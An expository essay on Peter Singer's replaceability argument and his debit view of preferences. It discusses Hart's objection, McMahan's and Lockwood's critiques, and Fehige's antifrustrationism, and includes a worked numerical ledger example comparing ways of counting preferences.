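# Singer's debit view of preferences and whether persons are replaceable

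## What it means to call a person replaceable

Moral philosophers call a being *replaceable* if creating another being can make up for the loss in killing it. The idea comes from arguments about eating meat. On this view, a farmer who painlessly kills one contented pig and breeds another in its place has left the world no worse. Peter Singer stated the idea most precisely. He accepted it for some animals but denied it for persons, by which he meant beings aware of themselves as having a past and a future. Much of the later debate is about whether he was justified in making an exception for persons.

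Suppose a man of forty lives alone and wants to go on living. Someone kills him painlessly in his sleep, and nobody misses him or ever learns of the killing. His death leads to the existence of a girl who otherwise would never have existed. She grows up and gets more of what she wants out of life than he would have got out of the rest of his. Most people will want to say that her life doesn't make up for his death. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its consequences for everyone it affects, find that answer surprisingly hard to defend, because things seem to have gone better with the girl than they would have gone with him.

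### What the word covers

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025) explains what Singer means in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* It can be permissible to kill an individual painlessly, provided that one also causes another to exist whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the victim's life would have contained. This compares the successor's whole life with only the remainder of the victim's, because killing the victim doesn't take away the years already lived. The older the victim is, the less good the successor's life has to contain. If the victim had forty good years left and the successor will have eighty of the same quality, the killing yields forty extra good years.

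McMahan's wording concerns what one may do, while the definition at the top concerns whether a loss has been made good. For a simple utilitarian the two are equivalent. Someone who believes in rights can accept that the girl's life makes good the loss but still hold that nobody may kill to bring her into existence. The claim can also be stronger or weaker, depending on whether an equally good successor is enough or only a much better one would do. McMahan points out that a person who is not replaceable one for one might still be replaceable by a large enough number of successors.

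Replacement differs from ordinary sacrifice in who benefits. If a killing saves five hospital patients, the people who gain already exist. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) allowed that the strong preferences of others could sometimes outweigh a victim's wish to go on living. A person whose wish is outweighed in this way can still be irreplaceable. In the case of the man and the girl, nobody who already exists gains anything, and the only gain is in a life that the killing makes possible.

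Replaceability in Singer's sense concerns the loss of a person's life itself, not the loss of someone who fills a role. An orchestra can replace its cellist without anyone dying or being brought into existence. People who protest that nobody could replace their mother usually mean that nobody else could be to them what she was. That may well be true, but it concerns her value to her children, and Singer's question also applies to a woman who had none.

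Replacement also differs from survival in another form. If the man woke the next morning in a new body, with his memories and plans intact, and this really was him, then he would not have died and there would be no loss for anyone to make up for. The girl is a different individual, who does not continue his life, finish his projects or remember his childhood. Any argument that he somehow lives on in her is about a different case.

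### Why fear and grief drop out

Besides ending a life, real killings frighten people who hear of them and devastate those who loved the victim. For utilitarians who count only pleasure and pain, this fear is an important reason to treat the killing of persons as especially serious, because only a being that knows it has a future can worry about losing it. Singer calls this reason indirect because it rests on what the killing does to others, and he notes that it doesn't apply if the killing is completely secret. He also finds it odd to object to murder on grounds that have so little to do with the person murdered.

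Grief is set aside in the same way. In a dialogue that Singer wrote for J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals*, he asks his daughter what would be wrong with painlessly killing the family dog, Max, and getting a puppy instead. He tells her that the family's distress is a side effect and does not make the killing wrong in itself. United Poultry Concerns' *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For* quotes the exchange with some disgust, objecting that it turns Max into a side effect of his own death and ignores the betrayal of an animal that trusted the family. But setting distress aside keeps the focus on Max, or the man, because if grief were the only objection, it would be fine to kill anyone who had no one to grieve for them.

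Singer uses the perfect secret murder to test what a theory counts as a loss, not as advice. To the worry that anyone who reasons about such a case has already gone wrong, he replies with a distinction between two levels of moral thinking, borrowed from his teacher R. M. Hare. In everyday life, people do best to follow broad rules, such as respecting the lives of those who want to live, because their calculations in the moment are likely to be hurried, angry or self-serving. Singer compares these rules to a tennis coach's instructions, which give better results over a season even if an unorthodox shot would occasionally have won the point. At what Hare called the critical level, where the secret killing belongs, a philosopher may ask what would follow if somebody broke the rule and the consequences really were better.

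### What counts as good, and whose good counts

Classical, or hedonistic, utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, while preference utilitarians hold that it is the one that best satisfies preferences, weighed impartially. Singer was for decades the best-known defender of preference utilitarianism. In an interview with the magazine The Sun, he called the hedonistic standard "a little too narrow". He granted that the two standards overlap a good deal, since most sentient beings strongly prefer to enjoy their lives and avoid pain.

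Hedonistic and preference utilitarians disagree about what counts against killing a man in his sleep. Because he felt nothing, the hedonist can count only the pleasure he would have had, a loss that any animal with a happy future can suffer. The preference utilitarian also counts his wish to go on living, which the killer thwarted even though the man never felt frustrated.

A separate choice is whose good to count. On what Singer calls the *total view*, good that comes from creating new beings counts the same as good added to existing lives. On the *prior-existence view*, we count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. McMahan finds the second label misleading because this view also counts people who will be born next century regardless of our choice, even though they don't exist before we make it. The girl exists only if the killer acts, so her life counts on the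 total view but not on the prior-existence view. On the prior-existence view, then, no being is replaceable, whether a person or a pig.

That does not settle the matter in favour of the prior-existence view, because each view has an awkward consequence. Singer shows this with two cases about having children. Suppose a couple's reasons for and against having a child exactly cancel out, for themselves and for everyone else, and the child would probably enjoy life. On the total view, the child's future pleasure is a significant reason to have it. Singer doubts that many couples would see it that way. Now suppose the child would inherit a genetic defect, live in misery and die before its second birthday. Surely that is a reason against conceiving it. Yet this child's existence also depends on the couple's decision, so on the prior-existence view its suffering does not count when they decide.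 The best solution Singer can find, which he says is not very good, is that the parents ought to end the child's life once it exists. They would then do no wrong in conceiving a child they knew they would be obliged to kill.

Singer came to think the prior-existence view was inadequate, partly because of Derek Parfit's case of two women planning to have children. He therefore needed a way to count the lives of possible beings without making everybody replaceable. He hoped to find one by moving from pleasure to preferences.

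### Receptacles

On the total view, Singer (2011) writes in *Taking Life*, an extract from *Practical Ethics*, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles of something valuable. It does not matter if one breaks, so long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. The philosopher Tom Regan used this image to object that utilitarians care about what is in the cup but have no regard for the cup itself.

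Singer warns that pleasures, unlike precious liquids, cannot exist apart from a conscious being, so even on the total view sentient beings are not merely receptacles. His warning can be taken further. When the man dies, nothing of his passes to the girl. His pleasures stop, and hers begin years later. The word "transfer" makes replacement sound like a kind of survival, which may explain some of replacement's appeal. A defender of the total view has to argue without that suggestion that one good has gone and another, at least as large, has appeared.

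### From pigs to people

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that the animals we eat are never the worse for being dead. The British essayist Leslie Stephen extended this into an argument about replacement in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), which Singer quotes: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Stephen added that if everyone were Jewish, there would be no pigs. His point was that meat eaters cause one animal's death but also pay for another to be raised in its place.

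Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, called this argument "the logic of the larder". *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* (Delon 2016) recounts why Salt thought it was confused. Someone who already exists may be glad to exist, he held, but nobody can argue from the standpoint of the non-existent, about whom there is nothing good or bad to say. Singer agreed with Salt in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975) but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*. He still did not support the meat trade. Stephen's argument applies only to animals whose lives are pleasant, which rules out factory farms. And if creating happy beings is good in itself, it seems we should replace most humans with a far larger number of small happy animals. If a meat eater replies that happy people are better than happy mice, the argument then supports eating plants,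 because the planet can feed more people on plants than on meat.

Salt also noticed that the argument must apply to humans, and Singer imagined a case to show how. Whenever a child is born, the parents can order a clone of it as a future organ donor. The clones grow in artificial wombs and are genetically altered so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. Carers raise them away from the parents, who might otherwise grow too fond of them to have them killed. The clones live like happy, well-tended babies until they are humanely killed for their organs, and the patients' payments fund the next generation of clones. If Buddhists object that the clones should live out their natural lifespan, a modern Leslie Stephen can answer that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones, because they would not exist if everyone were Buddhist.

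Anyone who accepts eating bacon but rejects the organ bank has to find a difference between the two, and Singer thinks that being human is not enough on its own. The case is effective against the meat eater, but it does not show that you or I are replaceable, because Singer deliberately gives the clones the minds of infants. If some beings are replaceable and others are not, the difference has to lie in the kind of mind they have.

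### Persons and merely conscious beings

Singer uses the word *person* in John Locke's sense, for a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". A person in this sense need not be human, and Singer holds that newborn infants are not persons. He describes persons as both rational and self-aware, but the argument about replacement depends mainly on their awareness of themselves as existing over time, because a being without it cannot want anything for its own future.

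A *merely conscious* being feels pleasure and pain but is not aware of itself as existing over time. Its wishes are about what is happening now, such as wanting this pain to stop or this warmth to go on. On Singer's account, those wishes do not last through sleep. If such a being is killed while unconscious and another like it is created, then from the standpoint of its own awareness, this is no different from falling asleep and waking up. This is why he thinks merely conscious beings come closer to the image of receptacles. He adds that their interests still count, so cruelty to them is still wrong even if replacing them is not.

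It is much less clear which animals belong in this class than how the class is defined. Replying to Singer's extract, the philosopher Lori Gruen gave the example of a cow walking to better grass. The cow wants something she will get only if she is alive a few minutes from now, whether or not she has any idea of life and death. Singer largely conceded the point. He now treats foresight as a matter of degree and holds that the wrongness of killing varies with it, and he says emphatically that he does not deny that dogs have future-directed preferences. The concession weakens the case for eating cows but does not affect whether the man of forty is replaceable, since nobody doubts that he is a person.

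### How the dispute developed

Singer has changed his account of why persons are irreplaceable more than once, so it matters which version a critic has in view.

- **1979:** In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (later printings give its year as 1980), Singer tentatively suggested applying the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to persons.
- **1993:** The second edition dropped that combination, as Ingmar Persson notes in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), and relied on preference utilitarianism alone to separate the two kinds of being, with a reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had argued that it could not.
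- **2011:** In the third edition Singer wrote that he could no longer maintain the 1993 position with any confidence, and added a kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences.
- **2014:** With Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, in *The Point of View of the Universe*, he went over to hedonistic utilitarianism, on which, by Delon's reading, persons are replaceable after all, though less easily than other animals.
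- **December 2025:** McMahan argued that Singer's defence against Hart fails, and that what protects persons from replacement is a moral constraint against killing them, together with the strength of their interest in going on living.

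## Why killing a person is wrong if preferences are what count

Singer treats persons differently from pigs because persons want things that only a future can bring them. Killing the man of forty thwarts his wish to go on living. Singer (1979), in *Killing Humans and Killing Animals*, had already argued that what matters is a being's capacity to see itself as a distinct entity with a future, not its species. He also held that a pleasant life is good in itself, so he accepted that killing an animal without this capacity can still take something good from the world.

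### The argument step by step

Singer gives the argument in continuous prose, but it breaks down into five steps.

1. Acting against any being's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it.
2. Persons nearly always prefer to go on living, and they hold many other preferences that they can satisfy only if they do.
3. Killing a person thwarts those preferences.
4. A merely conscious being has no preferences about its future, so a killer who acts instantly and painlessly thwarts none.
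5. Therefore the death of a person involves a loss that the birth of another does not make good, while a birth can make good the death of a merely conscious being.

*Practical Ethics* gives the examples of a student who looks forward to graduating, a child who wants to go to a birthday party, and a philosophy professor who hopes to write a book attacking some common moral beliefs. Singer thinks desires like these are central to most adults' lives. He says that snails and newborn babies can't have them.

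The first four steps show only that killing a person thwarts preferences and killing a snail does not. A new person, with new preferences to satisfy, might still make up for the loss. Hart raised this objection, and Singer tries to answer it with the debit view. The earlier steps also need checking, because if killing a person thwarts no preferences, there is no loss for a new person to make up for.

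Singer supports the contrast between persons and other beings by asking us to imagine being each in turn. The method comes from Hare, who held that people must be willing to accept their moral judgements from the position of everyone affected. Someone who imagines being a person finds desires about the future, such as to finish a degree, to have children or just to go on living. Someone who imagines being merely conscious finds only desires about the present. Singer concludes that death is a greater loss than a spell of unconsciousness for the person, but not for the merely conscious being. This is why he compares such a being's death to falling asleep. Its birth and death cancel out, because it has no interest in continuing to live that death could go against, just as it had no interest in starting to live that birth could serve.

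The comparison with sleep is weaker than it seems. It concerns how things are from the animal's point of view, but a man who dies in his sleep doesn't notice any difference either. If noticing a difference were the test, he would be replaceable too. He differs from the animal in the want he had when he fell asleep, so the argument depends on whether animals really lack such wants.

The imagining has a similar weakness. If I ask what I would want as a pig, I may find nothing about tomorrow, but if I ask what I would miss out on if I were killed, I find that I would have enjoyed tomorrow whether or not I ever thought about it. Singer asks the first question, which already assumes that preferences are what count. In his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) explains that he has since given up both that assumption and Hare's theory of ethics,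 from which he had derived it.

### When other people want you dead

Preference utilitarians weigh everybody's preferences, and some people have preferences about other people's lives. R. G. Frey, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, raised this in a comment on Singer's extract. Suppose millions of people come to want you dead, each about as strongly as you want to live. Unless your preference about your own life has some special priority, theirs will outweigh it, and the argument for killing you doesn't depend on anyone replacing you.

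Singer replied that every desire does count at the most fundamental level, including the sadist's and the rapist's. But he argued that victims of torture suffer far more than sadists do when they can't torture, so we should build laws and attitudes that give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions.

That works well enough for torture but helps much less with painless killing, where the victim doesn't suffer and we can compare only the strength of the preferences on each side. In *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, Zuolo (2016) argues that Singer cannot rule out in theory a case in which killing one person is the only way to satisfy another's stronger preferences. Preference utilitarians can therefore treat the wish to live as a reason against killing, usually a very strong one, but not as a prohibition.

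### Can a preference fail when nobody is left to mind?

Singer concedes in *Practical Ethics* that killing people does not thwart their desires in the same sense that an empty water bottle thwarts a thirsty hiker's desire for water. The hiker still wants water and is miserable without it, while people who have been killed no longer have their desires and don't suffer from leaving them unfulfilled.

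For a hedonistic utilitarian, that settles the question. A preference utilitarian has to hold that what matters is whether things turn out as a person wanted, not whether she finds out. Many people already believe this about the living. A man whose wife successfully deceives him for forty years has not had the marriage he wanted, even if he dies content.

A harder objection builds on Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us because we don't exist when it is present. McMahan (1992), in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, considers a version of this argument about desires, on which death may only remove a desire rather than frustrate it, because a desire that no longer exists can't go unsatisfied.

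His answer relies on Bernard Williams's distinction between two kinds of desire. A *conditional* desire matters only if one is going to be alive. Someone with an itch wants to scratch it, but she would be just as happy if the itch went away, and wanting to scratch gives her no reason to stay alive. A *categorical* desire, such as to see one's children grow up, does give one a reason to stay alive. Some desires fit neither class, such as McMahan's example of wanting justice in El Salvador. A person may want this whether or not she lives to see it, and it gives her no reason to stay alive if she can do nothing to bring it about. McMahan also pointed out in 2025 that we start life with no desires and acquire conditional ones before categorical ones.

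It makes no difference whether we satisfy a conditional desire or it disappears, but it does make a difference with a categorical desire. If a drug removed a composer's wish to finish her symphony and left her otherwise unchanged, she would feel no frustration, but she would still have lost something, unless she would rather not have had the wish. McMahan argues that if losing such a desire is bad for someone who lives on, it should also be bad for someone who dies, because the badness doesn't depend on noticing the loss.

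This is a good answer to the objection that death only removes desires. It doesn't answer Epicurus completely, because the composer, unlike the dead man, still exists to be harmed. McMahan acknowledges this and defends his view against the more general objection elsewhere.

### When the harm happens

If death harms the man of forty, it is hard to say when, because he is asleep at the moment of death and doesn't exist afterward. One answer is that the harm belongs to the life he has already led. The philosopher Michael Lockwood wrote that an early death makes a person's plans and preparations pointless in retrospect, like "roads that lead nowhere". McMahan adopts the idea and compares this harm to the harm that events after a person's death might do to her.

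Suppose a woman spends ten years training as a surgeon and someone kills her the week before she would have started work. The killer prevents her training from achieving its purpose, even though he can't change what she did in those years. A merely conscious being can't suffer this harm, because it has never prepared for anything.

But many of the wishes that death thwarts don't involve any preparation. The man may have done nothing about his wish to see another spring. A defender of Singer can still say that he was worse off for as long as he held that wish, because it would fail. This doesn't require backward causation, just as a bottle of wine doesn't have to change when it turns out to have been the last one in the cellar. It does sound strange, since nobody could have known it at the time.

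### Desires that would have failed anyway

McMahan thinks that death prevents the satisfaction of a desire only if the person would otherwise have satisfied it, or could reasonably expect to. A novelist might want above all to finish a book, but have no chance of finishing it even with another thirty years. On McMahan's view, someone who kills her does not thwart that desire, however important it is to her. Her misfortune with respect to the book is due to her circumstances rather than her death.

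In a 2002 article that Zuolo quotes, Suzanne Uniacke drew out a more uncomfortable consequence. If killing is wrong because it prevents preferences from being satisfied in the future, then a preference counts against killing only if it would have been satisfied. Ending a preference that was bound to be frustrated destroys nothing of value and even prevents something bad, the frustration itself, so on this reading the case for killing a person grows stronger the more intensely she wants something she will never get.

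Singer can appeal to the victim's wish to go on living, which would rarely have failed without the killer. But some people want twenty more years and have an undetected aneurysm that will burst tomorrow. Their wish for those years would have failed whatever the killer did. He takes only a day from them, so if only preferences that would otherwise have been satisfied count against him, he has done very little wrong. Singer can avoid this conclusion by holding that the killer wrongs his victim by acting against what she wants, whatever would have happened otherwise.

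### Why some killings come out worse than others

If killing is wrong because of the preferences it thwarts, how wrong it is depends on how many preferences the victim has and how strong they are. People differ a good deal in both. A person may want life for its own sake or as a means to other aims. An ambitious person has many aims that require a future, while a listless person wants little from hers, so killing the listless person thwarts less.

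The wish to live for its own sake doesn't restore equality, even though the listless usually have it too. Some people hold it more strongly than others, and its strength can be a poor guide to what they lose by dying. McMahan compares two people whose wish to go on living is equally intense. One wants to see his children grow up and to finish writing a book. The other is very old and ill, with few aims and almost no prospect of achieving any of them, but he is terrified of not existing. If the strength of the wish to live determined how bad death is, their deaths would be equally bad. McMahan finds that clearly wrong, because the father has much more to live for. He does allow that death is somewhat bad for the frightened man simply because the man wants so much to avoid it.

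Both measures give unequal results, and they rank people differently. The ambitious come first if we measure by aims, but if we measure by the strength of the wish to live, the frightened old man may come ahead of an ambitious woman too busy to think about death. A contented monk who has trained himself to want nothing has almost no protection on either measure.

Singer can reply that the law may still treat all lives as equal. Zuolo reports that Singer also observed, in a 1987 essay, that we don't generally think doctors should make the same effort to keep seriously ill patients alive whatever their age. The reply about the law fits his distinction between everyday rules and critical thinking. No court could measure how much a victim had wanted out of life, and if courts tried, murderers would plead that their victims were listless. But this supports equality only as a sensible policy, not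 as a truth about the victims. If a murder stays secret and no court is involved, the theory still implies that killing a listless person is less wrong than killing someone who wanted more out of life, and many people will think that the theory has left something out.

### Future goods that nobody wants yet

People who die young lose many things they had not yet begun to want. McMahan gives the example of someone who agrees to have a child only to please a partner, and then finds that being a parent matters more than anything he had cared about before. If he had died a year earlier, he would have lost this without ever having wanted it. McMahan also imagines a teenager who despises the middle-aged person he will become and would rather die young than turn into him. By middle age he would have been glad of his life, so McMahan thinks he too loses something by dying young.

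Singer's theory can account for some such cases, because it counts the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. A teenager in despair might want to live if he knew how his life would go. But this doesn't help with the reluctant parent, who might have known everything about parenthood and still felt indifferent until the child arrived.

Another possible repair is to count the preferences that the victim would later have formed and satisfied. McMahan replies that if preventing new preferences is bad, then failing to conceive someone is normally worse in this respect than killing someone, because it prevents a whole lifetime of preferences. We could restrict the principle to beings who already exist, but then preferences would explain little of why death is bad, and we might as well say that it is bad because it takes away future goods.

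The difficulty matters for replacement because a successor would gain years of life too. The years a victim wants differ from the successor's because someone already wants them. But nobody yet wants the years the victim has never thought about, and the same is true of the successor's years. If preference utilitarians count those unconsidered years as part of the victim's loss, they have to explain why a successor's years can't make up for them. If they don't count them, a nineteen-year-old who lives for the moment loses very little by dying.

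### Lockwood on sleeping infants and animals

Singer argued that beings without self-consciousness are replaceable because they lack the desire to live. Lockwood responded in *Singer on Killing and the Preference for Life* (*Inquiry*, 1979). According to a later paper, *General desires as grounds for the wrongness of killing*, he objected that short-term desires can also make killing wrong. He added that Singer's view permits killing infants and animals painlessly while they sleep, which he found hard to accept.

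A sleeping baby is a problem for the view that death is bad only because it thwarts desires. A baby who is awake may want someone to hold it, and its death would thwart that desire. An hour later the baby is asleep and wants nothing, so its death would thwart no desire. McMahan calls it absurd that death might be bad for the baby in the first case and not in the second.

Lockwood's solution was that a being can have an interest in a future benefit without having any preference for it. This protects the sleeping baby, but it also gives a foetus an interest in its future, which would make abortion directly wrong. *General desires as grounds for the wrongness of killing* suggests a way to avoid this, drawing on the philosopher D. M. Armstrong's view of general beliefs as standing dispositions. Someone who believes that fire burns is ready to expect any particular fire to burn, even when she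 isn't thinking about fires. If there are general desires of the same kind, a sleeping dog may have them and a foetus may not.

Singer can't easily reject this idea, because he relies on something like it himself. The man of forty isn't thinking about next year while he sleeps. He wants to see it only in the sense that the wish will guide him again when he wakes. If that is enough for the man's wish to count, then the dog's lasting fondness for walks seems to count for something too, even though the dog never thinks of itself as having a future.

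Singer's reply to another commentator, David Sztybel, also bears on Lockwood's own solution. Singer told him he was not sure that beings with no preferences about the future have an interest in continued life in any sense in which a merely possible being doesn't have an interest in coming into existence. If we count benefits that nobody wants, why count only those of beings who already exist? McMahan answers that Singer himself allows that a conscious being has an interest in as much pleasure as possible, and it can't have more pleasure unless it stays alive. An existing dog differs from a merely possible one because there is already a dog to lose the pleasure.

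### Cows, hens and degrees of foresight

Gruen's cow, which dies on its way to better grass, raises the same problem for animals that are awake. In her comments on Singer's extract, Gruen drew from the example the general principle that any desire that takes time to fulfil gives an animal an interest in staying alive, whether or not it has any concept of life or death. Hens, for example, gather material and choose a place to nest, and a puppy wants someone to cuddle it.

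If she is right, very few animals are merely conscious in Singer's sense. McMahan describes a creature that would qualify. It remembers just enough to see the second hand of a clock move smoothly, and nothing from more than a few seconds ago. It has no idea of a future and can't form intentions, but nearly all its experiences are extremely pleasant. He agrees that it would hardly matter if this creature died and another like it began to have similar experiences, but a pig is nothing like this creature.

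One could resist Gruen by denying that the cow has preferences in the sense that matters. Richard Chappell (2009), in *Can Death Harm Non-Persons?*, argues that when philosophers count preferences, they mean what someone ultimately values on reflection. A person who eats a sweet wants the pleasant taste. We can't explain an animal's eating by a further goal in the same way, but claiming that the animal values eating as an end in itself seems to over-intellectualise it. That may be right about cows, but Chappell sees that it doesn't settle whether death harms them. Pleasure is presumably good for animals whatever we call their desires, and if so, it is unclear why losing future pleasure shouldn't also harm them.

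Singer changed his mind when he conceded Gruen's point. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* quotes a 1993 passage in which he wrote that preference utilitarianism draws a "sufficiently sharp distinction" between self-conscious and other beings. The 2011 edition discusses studies that seem to show that scrub jays, birds of the crow family, anticipate the future. His new view gives grounds for thinking that killing Gruen's cow painlessly is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future.

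This is a sensible view of how wrong different killings are, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that some beings are replaceable and others are not. Singer argued that a birth can't make up for a thwarted preference. If that is true of the student's wish to graduate, it should also be true of the cow's wish to reach the grass, even though the cow loses much less.

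## Hart's objection and the ledger of unsatisfied preferences

H. L. A. Hart quickly challenged Singer's claim that a birth can't make up for a thwarted preference. In "Death and Utility", his May 1980 review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics* for *The New York Review of Books*, he argued that preference utilitarians have to treat persons as replaceable, just as hedonistic utilitarians do. Singer replied in a letter to the magazine that August, gave a fuller answer in the 1993 edition of his book, and reworked it in 2011. In his answer, he treats an unsatisfied preference as a kind of debt.

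### Why not new preferences?

Hart based his objection on two claims that Singer already accepted. The first is that preference utilitarianism is, in words that Singer quotes from Hart's review, "after all a form of maximizing utilitarianism". It tells us to satisfy preferences as much as we can, just as classical utilitarianism tells us to produce as much happiness as we can. The second is that other people's preferences can outweigh a person's wish to live. Hart then asked why a person's preferences could not also be "outweighed by new preferences created to take their place".

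The question is hard to answer because preference utilitarians don't usually care who holds a preference or how long they have held it. Suppose a preference utilitarian doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who wish to live. She won't ask which of them has held that wish longer. A wish formed last week counts as much as an equally strong one formed ten years ago, so it is unclear why a wish that someone will form next year should count for nothing.

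Singer denied that creating a preference and then satisfying it adds anything to the total. He could instead have said that nothing ever outweighs the wish to live, but that would have made the wish an absolute right, which utilitarians reject. He could also have adopted the prior-existence view and ignored anyone whose existence depends on the killing, but McMahan agrees with him that the case of the miserable child rules this out.

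### Thirst and appetite

Singer starts by asking what people would want for themselves, as Hare's method requires. If I imagine having an unsatisfied preference, I must want it satisfied, because that is what having the preference means. It is less obvious whether I would like to acquire a new preference and then satisfy it. Singer calls this a package deal and says the answer depends on what the preference is.

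People who know they will eat well in the evening may take a walk beforehand to work up an appetite. Some take supposed aphrodisiacs for a similar reason. But nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water. In each case, the person would create a new desire and fully satisfy it. If satisfied desires were good in themselves, people would have a reason to welcome the thirst as well as the appetite.

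Singer explains the difference by what people wanted beforehand. Working up an appetite helps a diner enjoy her dinner more, and she already wanted to enjoy it. Getting thirsty and then drinking gives her nothing she wanted before, since it creates a lack and then removes it. Singer concludes that creating and satisfying a preference is in itself neither good nor bad.

McMahan objects that a drink can be intensely pleasurable to someone dehydrated enough. This doesn't weaken Singer's view much, because a squash or tennis player who looks forward to that drink is in the same position as the diner. McMahan's more serious objection is that thirst is usually a conditional desire, and categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living, may work differently.

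A woman who has never cared about music might fall in love with the cello at thirty. From then on, there would always be some piece she wants to play and can't. She is unlikely to think she would have been better off without this unsatisfied desire. McMahan points out that people keep achieving their old aims and need new ones for their lives to stay good. He also quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that people who can satisfy every whim without effort are missing an essential part of happiness.

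Singer can say that the woman already wanted an absorbing life and that the cello gave her one. McMahan thinks Singer abandons the debit view by answering this way. If satisfying a new desire is never good in itself, it is unclear what would make the absorbing life good, or why anyone would want new desires that might end in frustration. Singer could reply that a general wish for an absorbing life is a preference like any other and needs no further justification. But then someone who came to love the cello without already having any such wish would have gained nothing by it.

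Going from new desires in an existing person to a new person is also a big step. The diner can consult her other preferences when she decides whether to take a walk, but someone who doesn't exist yet has none to consult. Hare tried to get round this in an argument about abortion. He reasoned that because I enjoy my life, I am glad that my parents didn't abort the foetus I developed from, so other things being equal I shouldn't abort a foetus that would become someone who enjoys life. Singer replies that Hare confuses putting myself in the place of someone who already exists with putting myself in the place of someone who may never exist. In the first case I find preferences that I can satisfy or thwart. In the second I have to create the preferences first, and a reason to satisfy an existing preference, such as a thirsty person's desire for water, is not a reason to create one.

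Singer's reply to Hare shows that imagining oneself in a satisfied person's place can't establish that creating her is good, but it doesn't show that creating her is neutral.

### The ledger as a formula

Singer suggests that we might think of creating an unsatisfied preference as entering a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debit and leaves no credit behind. He gives no formula, but it is easy to supply one. Give each preference a weight according to its strength. Let S be the total weight of the preferences that people satisfy, and U the total weight of those that stay unsatisfied. On the debit view, the value of an outcome is

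V = −U

On the credit account, which Hart's objection takes for granted, it is

V = S − U

On the debit view, the highest possible score is zero. A person can reach it by getting everything she wants or by wanting nothing. Satisfying an existing preference is still worthwhile, because it raises the score for that preference from minus its weight to zero.

If the same preferences will exist whatever we do, then S + U is a fixed total, T, and the credit formula becomes T − 2U. The two formulas then give the same ranking, because both rank our options by how little they leave unsatisfied. They can disagree only when our choice affects which preferences exist. A preference utilitarian could therefore make most everyday decisions without knowing which formula she accepts, which is why the dispute focuses on unusual cases such as deliberate thirst.

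Singer thinks of preferences much as we think of promises. Keeping a promise discharges an obligation, and nobody thinks we should make more promises so as to have more to keep. If you break a promise to a friend, you can't put things right by making twenty trivial promises to strangers and keeping them all. The comparison isn't perfect, because people are often glad to acquire new interests, but hardly anybody is glad to acquire new obligations.

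### Fehige's version

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defended a very similar view, which he called *antifrustrationism*. He assumed that how good or bad a world is depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argued that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good.

Singer's ledger follows from this. A satisfied preference is better than a frustrated one, so if having no preference is exactly as good as having a satisfied one, it is also better than having a frustrated one. A frustrated preference therefore makes a world worse, and satisfying it can at most prevent that. As Fehige put it, we have obligations to make "preferrers" satisfied but none to make satisfied preferrers.

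Fehige's paper appeared in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998) alongside Singer's "Possible Preferences", which returned to Hart. The two philosophers value preferences in the same way but for different purposes. Singer wanted to answer one objection and offered the ledger tentatively, as a metaphor. Fehige proposed a general theory of what makes worlds better or worse and derived moral principles from it. So he can't treat an awkward consequence as a place where the metaphor breaks down, as Singer sometimes can.

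### Ada and Ben

This example shows how the ledger affects Hart's objection. Ada holds preferences with a total weight of 100. If she lives, she will satisfy 90 of that and leave 10 unsatisfied. She will also form new preferences with a weight of 50 and satisfy 45 of that. If someone kills her now, all 100 will go unsatisfied and she will never form the new preferences. Her death would allow Ben to exist. Over his life he would form preferences with a weight of 300 and satisfy 290 of that.

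| Way of counting | Ada lives | Someone kills Ada and creates Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credit account | 135 − 15 = 120 | 290 − 10 − 100 = 180 |
| Debit view | −15 | −10 − 100 = −110 |
| Prior-existence view, with credits, counting only Ada | 120 | −100 |

Hart is right on the credit account. Killing Ada lowers the score for her own preferences by 220, from 120 to minus 100, but Ben adds 280, so the killing raises the total by 60.

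A defender of the credit account could try to protect Ada by giving frustration more weight. If a frustrated preference counts twice as much as a satisfied one, Ada's survival scores 105 and replacing her scores only 70. But the extra weight only raises the number of preferences a successor must satisfy for Ada to be replaceable. A successor who satisfied 330 instead of 290 would bring the score for replacing her up to 110, and Ada would be replaceable again.

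On the debit view, Ben's 290 satisfied preferences don't affect the total. He would add the same debit if he satisfied 29 or 2,900, as long as he left the same 10 unsatisfied. Killing Ada and replacing her with Ben makes the total worse by 95. The killer prevents her from satisfying preferences with a weight of 90, and Ben adds 10 that he can't satisfy. But Ada never forms the later preferences that she would have failed to satisfy, which reduces the debit by 5. Her other existing preferences, with a weight of 10, would have gone unsatisfied anyway, so they don't count against the killer.

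That saving of 5 is an odd feature of the ledger. Most people would think that the interests Ada will develop later are part of what she loses by dying, and they count for 40 on the credit account. On the debit view they are a small liability, so all of Ada's protection comes from what she wants now.

The prior-existence view protects Ada without any such arithmetic because it leaves Ben out altogether. It would leave him out even if his figures were reversed, with 10 preferences satisfied and 290 not, so the table would still show 120 and minus 100. Singer thinks the ledger can improve on this view.

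### Why we may leave happy children uncreated

Most people think the couple in Singer's two cases would do wrong to conceive the miserable child, but few think they would do wrong not to conceive the happy one. Jan Narveson first discussed this difference in 1967. McMahan later named it "the Asymmetry", and philosophers now usually call it the *procreation asymmetry*. It is puzzling because, if a child's future suffering is a reason not to have the child, a child's future happiness seems an equally good reason to have the child.

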